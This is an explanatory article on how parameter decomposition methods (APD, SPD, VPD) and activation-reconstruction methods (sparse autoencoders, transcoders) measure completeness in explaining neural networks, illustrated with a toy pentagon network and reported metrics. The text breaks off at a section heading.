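# Completeness objectives in the parameter decomposition of neural networks

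## Weights, activations and what it means to account for a whole network

Parameter decomposition methods split a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into components that must add up to the original weights. They look for a split in which a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Researchers developed these methods in 2025 and 2026 within mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a trained network runs. The field's older and more common methods instead approximate a network's activations, the numbers that appear inside it while it runs. Both families test for completeness, the degree to which an explanation accounts for everything a network computes, but they do so in different ways. It is unclear whether a test on the weights is stricter, or whether passing it amounts to an explanation.

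### A network small enough to work through

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by a fixed sequence of steps. Most of the computation is multiplication by weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Applying a matrix to a list means multiplying each row with the list, entry by entry, and adding up the products, which gives one new number per row. Between or after the matrices, the network applies a nonlinearity, a simple function that acts on each number separately. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without nonlinearities, a single matrix could replace any stack of matrices. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

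One of the networks that *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) decomposes is small enough to follow by hand. Its input is five numbers, most of them zero at any one time. A matrix W maps the five numbers to two activations, and Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, maps the two back to five. The network then adds a constant (the bias) to each number and applies ReLU, so its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The network is trained to return its input unchanged.

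After training, the five columns of W often point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose, for illustration, that each column has length √1.5, about 1.22, and that the bias is −0.5 everywhere. The input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) then produces the activations (1.22, 0), which is simply the first column of W. The rest of the forward pass runs like this:

| Output slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
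| After the second matrix | 1.50 | 0.46 | −1.21 | −1.21 | 0.46 |
| After the bias | 1.00 | −0.04 | −1.71 | −1.71 | −0.04 |
| After ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reproduces the input exactly, although it has only two activations to represent five possible inputs. Researchers call this superposition. A network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works only when few inputs are on at once. When inputs 1 and 2 are both 1, the network outputs 1.46 for each because their directions overlap.

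A rank-one matrix is an outer product uvᵀ of two vectors, so its entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Given an input x, it takes the dot product of v with x and outputs u scaled by the result, so v is its reading direction and u its writing direction. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. W has rank 2, but it can also be split into five rank-one pieces, one for each column: the first reads input 1 and writes (1.22, 0), the second reads input 2 and writes (0.38, 1.16), and so on around the pentagon. Braun and colleagues point out that singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, never returns more pieces than the rank, so it cannot find these five.

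Reading and writing directions exist in language models too. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found a rank-one piece that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. When they replaced its writing direction with one that favours the letter o, the model became more likely to produce surprised faces. They say they cherry-picked this example, but it shows clearly what the two directions do.

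Ablating a part of a network means removing it or scaling it down, then running the network again. When only input 1 of the pentagon network is on, pieces 2 to 5 of the first matrix read inputs that are zero, so ablating them changes nothing. Piece 2 of the second matrix adds 0.46 to slot 2. Ablating it lowers the slot from −0.04 to −0.5, but ReLU turns either value into zero. Bushnaq and colleagues give these same two reasons why part of a network's weights can go unused on an input: the weights read from directions where there is no activation, or a later nonlinearity removes their effect. Ablating piece 1 of the second matrix, however, makes every output zero.

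One measure of this error is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between two lists, which is 0.2 here. Language models need other measures because their output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The small language model in the 2026 paper has a cross-entropy of 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in fifteen. KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, as the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens, and is zero only when they are the same. The difference between cross-entropy and KL divergence matters for judging a decomposition because two models can have the same cross-entropy on real text and still make different individual predictions.

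### Why interpretability needs parts

Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a neural network's learned weights into human-interpretable algorithms. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a more ambitious goal of completely specifying the network's computation, potentially as explicitly as pseudocode.

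Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likened a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory while it runs. A language model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to learn its behaviour by going through them. Programmers have the same problem with ordinary software, but they can 	read the code, which is a finite description, piece by piece. A network's weights are also a finite description, but training does not mark where one piece ends and the next begins.

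The divisions built into a network's architecture are a poor guide to how to break it into parts for study. Neurons, whole layers and attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a text) often take part in several unrelated computations, or share one computation among them. Braun and colleagues remark that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network would be perfectly accurate, but needlessly long and made of units that mix different functions. Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a list of every weight leaves nothing out. It is harder to give a complete account whose parts are simple enough to study one at a time, with only a few of them mattering on any given input.

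That last condition rests partly on an assumption Bushnaq and colleagues make in the 2026 paper, that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input. If a network did, they note, no method could separate it into functional units.

### Results of computation, or the thing that computes

Most decomposition work so far has started from activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and represents each list of activations as a combination of a few of them. A transcoder is a sparse model that learns to predict a layer's output activations from its input activations. Both are forms of activation reconstruction. They let researchers ask "what fired and what did it do?", as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) puts it. Even the developers of parameter decomposition credit these methods with large advances in understanding what networks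 represent.

Methods that decompose activations have been criticised for studying the results of a computation rather than the computation itself. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, which reflect patterns in the data, rather than the features that the model's computations use. A commenter on the post gave an example, and the authors agreed with it. Suppose that the data lie along a complicated curve in a plane, and that a layer only rotates the plane. A transcoder would split the curve into many features and learn where the layer sends each one, although the layer contains only a rotation and no information about the curve. In the weights, this rotation is a single two-by-two matrix.

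The example shows that activation methods can go wrong, but not how often they do so in practice. One of the authors acknowledged in the same thread that the argument was not conclusive. Other readers thought that researchers could repair most of the problem by checking how each feature affects the output. The reply was that ordinary neurons already represent the activations without error and could be "repaired" in the same way. On this view, the whole job of a decomposition is to work out the model's own features from its later computations, so a method that leaves this step for afterwards has not done that job.

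The positive case for decomposing weights is that training stores whatever a network has learned in them. Braun and colleagues therefore look for mechanisms in the form of parameter components, which are vectors with one entry for every weight in the network, so a single component can span many neurons, heads and layers. They give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. They argue that a single direction in weight space would still implement that fact, and that deleting it would not change the network's behavior on inputs where the fact plays no role. There is also an engineering motive, because anyone who wants to edit a model has to change its weights, and an explanation based on a substitute model does not show which ones to change.

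Olah's note gives the best reason to doubt weight decomposition. He argues that a weight makes sense only to someone who already understands the activations on either side of it, just as a line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. On this view, the activations have to be decomposed first. Rank-one pieces partly answer this objection, because their reading and writing directions are directions among the activations, so splitting the weights also proposes a set of variables. But the numbers in a reading direction do not reveal what it detects, so interpreting the pieces still requires studying the data. Bushnaq and colleagues did this by looking at the texts on which each piece was active.

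### The three methods

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey at Apollo Research introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) followed that June with *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which introduced the method of the same name (SPD). By then they had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, but they had done most of the work at Apollo. Goodfire published adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already taken, in May 2026, in a paper dated April. Its eight authors include researchers from Goodfire and the research programme MATS, and one independent researcher.

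APD trains whole parameter components, each as large as the network, which took too much compute and was too unreliable for anything beyond toy models. SPD and VPD instead train subcomponents, rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix, which a researcher can group into full components afterwards. SPD was also first tested on toy models. VPD was used on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters* specifies that the decomposition covers 28 million of those parameters and leaves out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into activations and back, so even a "full" decomposition doesn't cover every parameter.

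Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey co-wrote all three papers, so most of the evidence about how well the methods work comes from the people who developed them. A later paper, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), presents a method that recovers only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data, which takes much less compute than decomposing the whole network. It argues, reasonably, that a partial decomposition can also be useful, but this is a different goal from completeness.

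### What "complete" can mean

A claim that some decomposition is complete can answer any of three questions, and a decomposition can pass on one while failing on another.

In the pentagon network, the five column pieces of W sum to W. So do two other rank-one pieces, one holding the top row of W with zeros below, the other holding the bottom row with zeros above. But the row pieces are useless as parts, because every input except the first needs both of them. The sum therefore shows that a set of parts leaves out nothing in W, but not that it divides W sensibly.

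Braun and colleagues observe that components which sum to the original weights must together behave like the original network, whereas different weights can also produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged on all inputs. In this respect, matching the weights is a stricter demand than matching the behaviour. But the guarantee holds only when every component is active. If a method keeps a few components and drops the rest, one has to run the reduced network to check whether it still reproduces the original behaviour. SPD and VPD also run the network with the supposedly unused components partly active, in many combinations.

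Parts that reconstruct a network well may still not explain how it computes its behaviour. In their work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction a "necessary (though not sufficient)" condition for having found a network's real mechanisms, and they describe their own explanations as incomplete. Those explanations are attribution graphs, which record how strongly one subcomponent influences another. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph alone. The pentagon network has the same gap. Someone who knows all five pieces, and knows that piece 1 is in use, still cannot say why slots 2 and 5 end at zero after receiving 0.46 each, because the zeros come from the bias and the ReLU, which are not among the pieces.

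Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, written for a wider audience, makes a stronger claim than the research paper. It concludes that if the pieces sum to the network, are simple, are rarely needed and still behave like the original, "we can be confident that we've found real, computational structure." The paper calls such pieces strong candidates for the network's mechanisms, and a footnote adds that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Each of the three questions needs its own test. The following sections take them in turn, starting with how activation methods measure completeness, the standard that parameter decomposition has to beat.

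## Completeness measured by reconstructing activations

Researchers can measure the error in an approximation of a network's activations by comparing either the activations or the network's output with the originals. An approximation can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### What the methods train for

Given a list of activations x, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns an approximation x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the standard version. An encoder computes a much longer list, z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), whose entries researchers call features or latents. A decoder then adds up one learned direction per feature, each scaled by its entry in z, which gives x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

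L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their approximation. The second is a penalty on the features in use, weighted by λ.

In the pentagon network, the two terms conflict. When one input is on, the two activations form an arrow of length 1.22 pointing to one of the five corners. An SAE with one unit-length direction per corner could reproduce the arrow exactly with a single feature at 1.22. But if λ is 0.3, the loss is lowest with the feature at 1.07, because this shrinkage adds about 0.02 to the squared error and reduces the penalty by 0.045. Gao and colleagues avoid the shrinkage with TopK, which keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. Because TopK enforces sparsity directly, the main loss contains only the squared error.

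A transcoder f has nearly the same form. It usually replaces an MLP, the part of a language model's layer that consists of a matrix, a nonlinearity and another matrix. The error term becomes ‖MLP(x) − f(x)‖², where x is now the MLP's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced transcoders for models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), the transcoder for one layer of a 160-million-parameter model is f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂. TopK keeps only 32 features on at a time, and the extra matrix W_skip computes the linear part of the layer.

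A per-layer transcoder (PLT) covers one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs at the AI company Anthropic. If aᵢ is the list of features at layer i, the approximation of the MLP output yⱼ at layer j is

ŷⱼ = W₁ⱼa₁ + W₂ⱼa₂ + … + Wⱼⱼaⱼ

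and the loss is the sum of ‖yⱼ − ŷⱼ‖² over all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

### From activation error to output error

The usual score for reconstructed activations is the fraction of variance unexplained. It is the squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. In the pentagon example, the five corners average to zero, so the squared error of guessing the average is the squared length of each arrow, 1.5. The reconstruction's squared error is 0.15², or 0.0225, so the fraction unexplained is 1.5%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the unsquared ratio ‖h − ĥ‖/‖h‖, which is 12% for the same error. Different papers can therefore report very different percentages for equally good reconstructions.

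Neither number measures the effect on the output. If the shrunken arrow goes through the rest of the pentagon network, slot 1 comes out at 0.82 instead of 1. The network subtracts a fixed bias of 0.5 from a number that is now too small, so an error of 1.5% of the variance becomes an 18% error in the output. Researchers therefore also splice the reconstruction into the network by replacing x with x̂ during the forward pass. The resulting rise in prediction loss is called the cross-entropy degradation.

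A rise of 0.13, say, is hard to judge on its own. A common solution is to compare it with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Measuring how much of the loss caused by zeroing activations a reconstruction recovers makes most reconstructions look good, because a model predicts very poorly without the activations that carry everything from one layer to the next. For example, if a model has a cross-entropy loss of 2.71 and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, and zeroing leaves it guessing uniformly, its loss rises to 10.83. A reconstruction that raises the loss to 2.84 then scores 98.4%. Gao and colleagues criticised the score for this reason in 2024, but *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* still used it in July 2026.

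### Pretraining compute recovered

Gao and colleagues proposed estimating how much training compute it would take to produce a language model as good as the one with the reconstruction spliced in. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced that layer's activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The SAE's zero-ablation score was 98.2%.

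The two figures are so far apart because a language model's loss falls quickly early in training and very slowly later. Bushnaq and colleagues give several points on the training curve of their small language model:

| Cross-entropy | Rise over the finished model | Share of training compute at which the model had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.71 | 0 | 100% |
| 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
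| 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

The last 17.6% of training lowered the loss by about 0.01. Earlier, only 3.8% of training, from 8.0% to 11.8%, lowered it by 0.08. A replacement that raises the loss by 0.01 therefore matches a model trained with almost a fifth less compute, and one that raises it by 0.13 matches a model trained with nearly three quarters less. The reconstruction that scored 98.4% in the example above would score 26.9% on this measure.

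The compute measure is more informative, but it depends on how long the developers trained the original model. If they had trained it for twice as long and gained almost nothing, a replacement with the same loss as before would score about half as much. The measure's definition also varies. Gao and colleagues compare the spliced model with a language model trained to the same loss, while Bushnaq and colleagues look up the loss on the original model's own training curve. Developers commonly lower the learning rate (the size of each training step) towards the end of a run, which brings the loss down. A model halfway through a long run therefore usually has a higher loss than one that finished a run half as long, so the lookup method tends to give higher percentages.

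Apart from the GPT-4 figure, Bushnaq and colleagues know of no work on activation methods that reports this measure. They consider their own 8% to 27% favourable by comparison because they replaced almost the whole model rather than one layer, but they add that the comparison assumes both models were trained about equally efficiently. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same error, so part of the gap may reflect the difference in size between GPT-4 and a four-layer model.

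### What the error contains

The error term is the difference between the true activations and the reconstruction, x − x̂. Part of it comes from features the SAE is too small to learn, and a larger SAE reduces that part. But when Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of error against SAE size, the fit improved substantially after they added a constant for error that remains at any size. They suspected that activations contain structure other than sparse directions or, in the extreme case, noise.

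Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAE reconstruction error in three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map from the activations to the SAE's error. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. This is surprising because an SAE should be able to learn linear patterns in the activations. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the map could not predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. New SAEs trained on this part reconstructed it less well, and found less interpretable features, than SAEs trained on the predictable part.

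This persistent part affects the network's predictions. Engels and colleagues found that both parts of the reconstruction error raise the cross-entropy in proportion to their size. They also found that larger SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Their claim that the persistent part would remain in even larger SAEs is an extrapolation from existing ones, though those span several orders of magnitude in size.

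### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Errors compound when a transcoder replaces every MLP at once, because each layer receives inputs that earlier errors have already changed. When Ameisen and colleagues did this in an 18-layer model, their largest cross-layer transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original model on half of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

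To study a single prompt, they therefore add the missing error back at every layer. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others, and the factors that rescale activations between layers. The result matches the original model's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms differ for every input.

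An attribution graph of the prompt shows each correction as an error node, which influences later nodes but has no inputs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores that measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's inputs that comes from features or input tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. This is a much narrower notion than completeness in general. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output through features alone.

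For representative graphs with ten million features, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 for a CLT and 0.78 for PLTs. The replacement scores differ much more, at 0.61 and 0.37, mostly because of path length. The average path is 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. If 80% of the influence at each step comes from features, then about 60% of the influence along a CLT path (0.80 to the power of 2.3) never meets an error node. For the PLTs, the figure is about 40% (0.78 to the power of 3.7). These rough estimates show how an error of about a fifth per step can leave more than half of the influence along full paths unexplained.

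More recent figures vary widely. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents software for training CLTs and gives approximate results for GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. *Chessformer* (2026) covers two layers of a chess-playing model.

| Work | What it reconstructs | Reconstruction error | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | MLPs of an 18-layer model | 11.5% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
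| Ameisen and colleagues | MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% | – | – |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | 20–30% | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* | Activations at single tokens | 16–17% | – | – |
| *Chessformer* | MLPs in two layers | 1.6% | – | – |

In the language-model results, roughly a tenth to a third of the activations remains unexplained. *CLT-Forge* reports a larger reconstruction error than that of the 18-layer model, but better graph scores. The models and prompts differ, so these scores don't show that its CLTs are better, but they are a reason not to infer one kind of score from the other.

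A good average can also hide prompts whose activations are reconstructed badly. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors* argues that error nodes matter most on complex, rare or unfamiliar prompts. Safety researchers may want to understand these prompts in particular.

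Some missing computation never appears as error, so a graph could have a perfect completeness score and still lack the step that explains the answer. Because the method freezes the attention patterns, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but omits that the model attended to that name because the word before it was "Aunt".

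### Matching each layer or matching the output

All the losses so far are local, because they compare activations at the layer where the approximation sits. End-to-end training instead runs the rest of the network and compares the final outputs. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes this as replacing the squared error with the KL divergence between the predictions of the original model and those of the model with the approximation spliced in. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared local and end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 small. Features from the local SAEs clustered more tightly, which suggests that local training splits one feature into several near-duplicates.

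Local training uses capacity on every pattern in the activations, including those that later layers do not use. End-to-end training avoids this, but it does not constrain the intermediate activations, so an approximation can produce the right output through a different computation from the network's. The GPT-2 experiments included a compromise that trains the approximation to match both the output and the activations of all later layers.

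*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a good argument for local matching. Two sorting programs can return the same sorted list by different methods, but if their memory contents must also match after every step, they are probably the same program. Similarly, a transcoder that matches the network layer by layer can diverge from it only within each layer. End-to-end transcoders are less constrained, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that they learned to compensate for one another's errors.

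### What a perfect score would leave open

A transcoder that reached zero error at every layer on all the test data would produce the same values as the network on that data. This would be a strong result, far better than any in the table, but it would not show that the transcoder computes those values in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function and go wrong on other inputs.

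SAEs have a similar problem. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE has unlimited features and only one is active at a time. This SAE could assign a feature to every possible activation, which would make the reconstruction perfect and sparse but reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the problem to functional form. A transcoder has far more units than the layer it replaces, and often a different nonlinearity, so it can represent computations that the original layer cannot. For example, whether a TopK feature stays active depends on how strong the other features are, whereas a neuron in an ordinary MLP applies its nonlinearity independently of the other neurons. Researchers have to choose the form of the replacement before they know what form the computation takes, and they cannot tell from a good score whether they chose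 well.

Olah built a small example in which this goes wrong. The network computes the absolute value of each input separately, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random data finds this solution. Olah then made 5% of the data copies of a single input p, which has 1 in the first three slots and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature for p, because one feature is sparser than the three that the correct solution needs. This feature has the form p·ReLU(λp·x − b). With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, it contributes 1 to each of the first three outputs on p. If the third input drops to 0.5, the feature's contribution to each of these outputs drops to 0.5, although in the original network only the third output depends on the third input.

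Olah mostly removed the feature by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah calls the results preliminary and warns that an exact match may be undesirable in networks with superposition, because overlapping features blur the Jacobian.

CLTs can also diverge from the model's computation because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with known logic to show that a CLT can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same result. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this because the shortcut needs fewer features. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

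One can test for such differences by disturbing both models in the same way and comparing the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their local replacement model. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical), but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancy grew considerably over later layers. The concern about functional form therefore has some empirical support, although these figures also include the effects of freezing attention and normalisation.

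### The case for activation methods

Part of the objection does not apply to SAEs. Olah points out that an SAE only describes what the activations contain, and such a description can be valid without imitating any computation. The danger began with transcoders, which researchers use to model how a layer works. But transcoders have a different functional form partly by design, because the original neurons are so hard to read. Researchers can still check individual claims in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues turned features off, the influence of one feature on another in their graphs correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect.

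These methods also use error nodes to mark where an explanation is incomplete, and anyone can calculate how much influence passes through those nodes. Ameisen and colleagues identified mechanisms that held up in tests despite the error nodes, and they call their circuits partial descriptions. A partial description may be enough for someone who wants to know how a model picks a rhyme or adds two numbers.

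Scale is the strongest practical argument for reconstructing activations. Researchers have applied SAEs to GPT-4 and CLTs with 30 million features to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, while they have so far applied VPD only to a small four-layer model. Smaller groups can now train CLTs too. *CLT-Forge* reports training one for the one-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs. People from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, the company behind VPD, published replications and extensions of attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. Parameter decomposition does not yet have that much independent support.

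## Requiring the components to sum to the weights

The activation methods of the last section measure completeness on a set of test inputs. Parameter decomposition starts from a condition that involves no inputs at all: the components must add up to the original weights. This is parameter faithfulness. If θ is the list of all the weights in a network, and P₁ to P_C are C components, each a list of the same length, the condition is

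θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Anyone who has the weights can check this by addition, without running the network or choosing any data to run it on.

### From a penalty to an exact sum

APD and SPD only approximate the sum. Braun and colleagues train APD's components to minimise the mean squared error between θ and the sum, alongside other losses that favour few active components and low ranks. SPD keeps this penalty but applies it to rank-one subcomponents. If U_c and V_c are the writing and reading directions of subcomponent c in a weight matrix W, the loss is

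L = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ (Wᵢⱼ − Σ_c Uᵢ_c Vⱼ_c)²

where the outer sum runs over every entry of every matrix, and N is the total number of weights. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues note that the aims of the method trade off against one another, so training minimises a weighted total and need not bring any single loss to zero. Whatever gap remains between the subcomponents and the weights then drops out of sight, because SPD builds its test networks from the subcomponents alone.

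VPD keeps track of the gap. For each matrix, Bushnaq and colleagues define a remainder, which they call the Δ-component:

Δ = W − UVᵀ

The columns of U and V are the writing and reading directions of all the subcomponents, so UVᵀ is the sum of the subcomponents. The remainder is defined as W − UVᵀ, so adding it to the subcomponents always gives W, even before training. Since the sum is guaranteed, the important question is whether the remainder affects the network's output. VPD fixes the remainder's causal importance at 0 on every input, which amounts to claiming that the network never needs it. During training, VPD tests this claim by scaling the remainder by factors between 0 and 1 and checking whether the output changes.

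VPD also penalises the size of the remainder, using the same formula as SPD. In theory the test runs should be enough to keep the remainder from affecting the output, but in practice they never bring the error to zero. Because the remainder can have any rank, it could hold a more complicated computation than any subcomponent.

Components and a remainder can sum exactly to the weights even when the components alone do not reproduce the network's outputs. Suppose that a method finds the five column pieces in both matrices of the pentagon network, but makes each one only four fifths of its proper length. The remainder of each matrix is then a fifth of that matrix, and adding it back restores the network exactly. Without the remainder, the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) produces 0.46 in slot 1, where the original network produces 1.

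### Matching the weights and matching the behaviour

Braun and colleagues call their criterion "stricter" than behavioural faithfulness, a standard from research on circuits, which are small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. They did not compare it with reconstructing activations, so we would need a separate argument to establish whether it is also stricter than the standard an SAE or a transcoder has to meet.

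If the components sum exactly to the original network's weights, a network built from their sum has the same activations in every layer and the same output on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Changing an activation partway through also has the same effects in both networks. A transcoder with no error on its test data comes with none of these guarantees.

The converse fails because different weights can compute the same function, as the ReLU neuron with doubled incoming and halved outgoing weights showed. For example, that rescaling turns 3·ReLU(2x − 1) into 1.5·ReLU(4x − 2), which is the same function. The squared differences between the three parameters are 4, 1 and 2.25, so the mean squared error is 2.4. Rescaling by a million instead of two would make the weight error enormous without changing the function.

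This exact trick depends on ReLU, so it does not work in the language model that VPD decomposed, which uses a smoother nonlinearity called GELU. However, that model has other symmetries. Its attention layers compare positions by multiplying the outputs of a query matrix and a key matrix, so doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the model's output unchanged. Reordering the neurons of an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also preserves the output.

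In all these cases, most people would say the two sets of weights carry out the same computation. A measure that distinguishes them is stricter, but the extra strictness is irrelevant to whether anyone has understood the network. In other cases, two networks produce the same outputs through different computations. One might compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and another as 2·ReLU(x) − x, with a connection that carries x past the nonlinearity. Comparing outputs cannot distinguish these networks, but comparing either their weights or their neurons' activations can. This example therefore counts against end-to-end training more than against methods that match every layer.

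### Weight error and activation error in a linear layer

Exact sums are rare without a remainder, so it matters how the two kinds of error are related when they are not zero. For a layer with no nonlinearity, the relation takes one line of algebra. Suppose that the layer computes Wx and that the components sum to W − Δ. On the input x, the layer's output is then wrong by Δx. Since ‖Δx‖² equals tr(ΔxxᵀΔᵀ), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, averaging over the data gives

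average of ‖Δx‖² = tr(ΔΣΔᵀ)

Here Σ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, whose entries are the averages of xᵢxⱼ. The squared weight error, summed over all entries, is tr(ΔΔᵀ), the same expression without Σ. Weight error is therefore the activation error that the layer would have if its inputs were uncorrelated and all had an average square of 1. With actual data, weight errors contribute more to the activation error in directions where the inputs tend to be large.

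If Δ is zero, the activation error is zero on any data. The converse requires Σ to have full rank, meaning that the data span the input space. Suppose a layer has two inputs that are always equal in the data, and its output is x₁ + x₂, so its weights are (1, 1). A replacement with weights (2, 0) makes no error on these data. But on the input (1, 0), which the data never contain, the original returns 1 and the replacement returns 2. Comparing the weights reveals this mistake, which the activation error misses because the inputs are correlated in the training data.

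Sometimes, though, the neglected directions don't matter on any input. One of the toy networks that Braun and colleagues decompose has 100 inputs, which a fixed random matrix spreads over 1,000 activations. These activations are the input to an MLP with 50 neurons, whose first matrix therefore has 50,000 weights. Because the network has only 100 inputs, the activations always lie in the same 100 dimensions. Changing the matrix in the other 900 dimensions, which account for 45,000 independent numbers, would not change the output on any possible input. The loss doesn't depend on these numbers, so their values after training are determined by the starting values and the way the optimiser adjusts each weight. Parameter faithfulness requires a decomposition to reproduce these arbitrary numbers along with everything that the network learned.

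When neither error is zero, a decomposition can do better on one measure and worse on the other. Suppose that a layer has one output and two uncorrelated inputs, one with an average square of 100 and the other with an average square of 0.01, so that Σ = diag(100, 0.01). Two possible mistakes compare as follows:

| Mistake | Squared weight error | Squared activation error |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the large input is off by 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
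| Weight on the small input is off by 5 | 25 | 0.25 |

The mistake on the small input is 2,500 times worse than the other when measured by the weights, but four times better when measured by the activations. Requiring a squared weight error below 0.1 would let the more damaging mistake through, while requiring an activation error below 0.5 would let through a weight that is off by 5.

The eigenvalues of Σ, here 100 and 0.01, limit how far the two measures can diverge. The activation error always lies between the weight error times the smallest eigenvalue and the weight error times the largest. So if the weight error is 0.01, the activation error can be at most 1, and if the activation error is 0.25, the weight error can be at most 25. Both mistakes in the table are exactly at these limits.

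So parameter faithfulness is the stricter condition when the sum is exact, but once there is any error, a sum that is closer to the weights is not necessarily closer to the network's computation. ReLU can remove an activation error, as it does in the pentagon network when a slot is negative with or without the error, and later matrices can amplify one. The effect on the output therefore has to be measured separately, by running the network.

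### How much the sum leaves open

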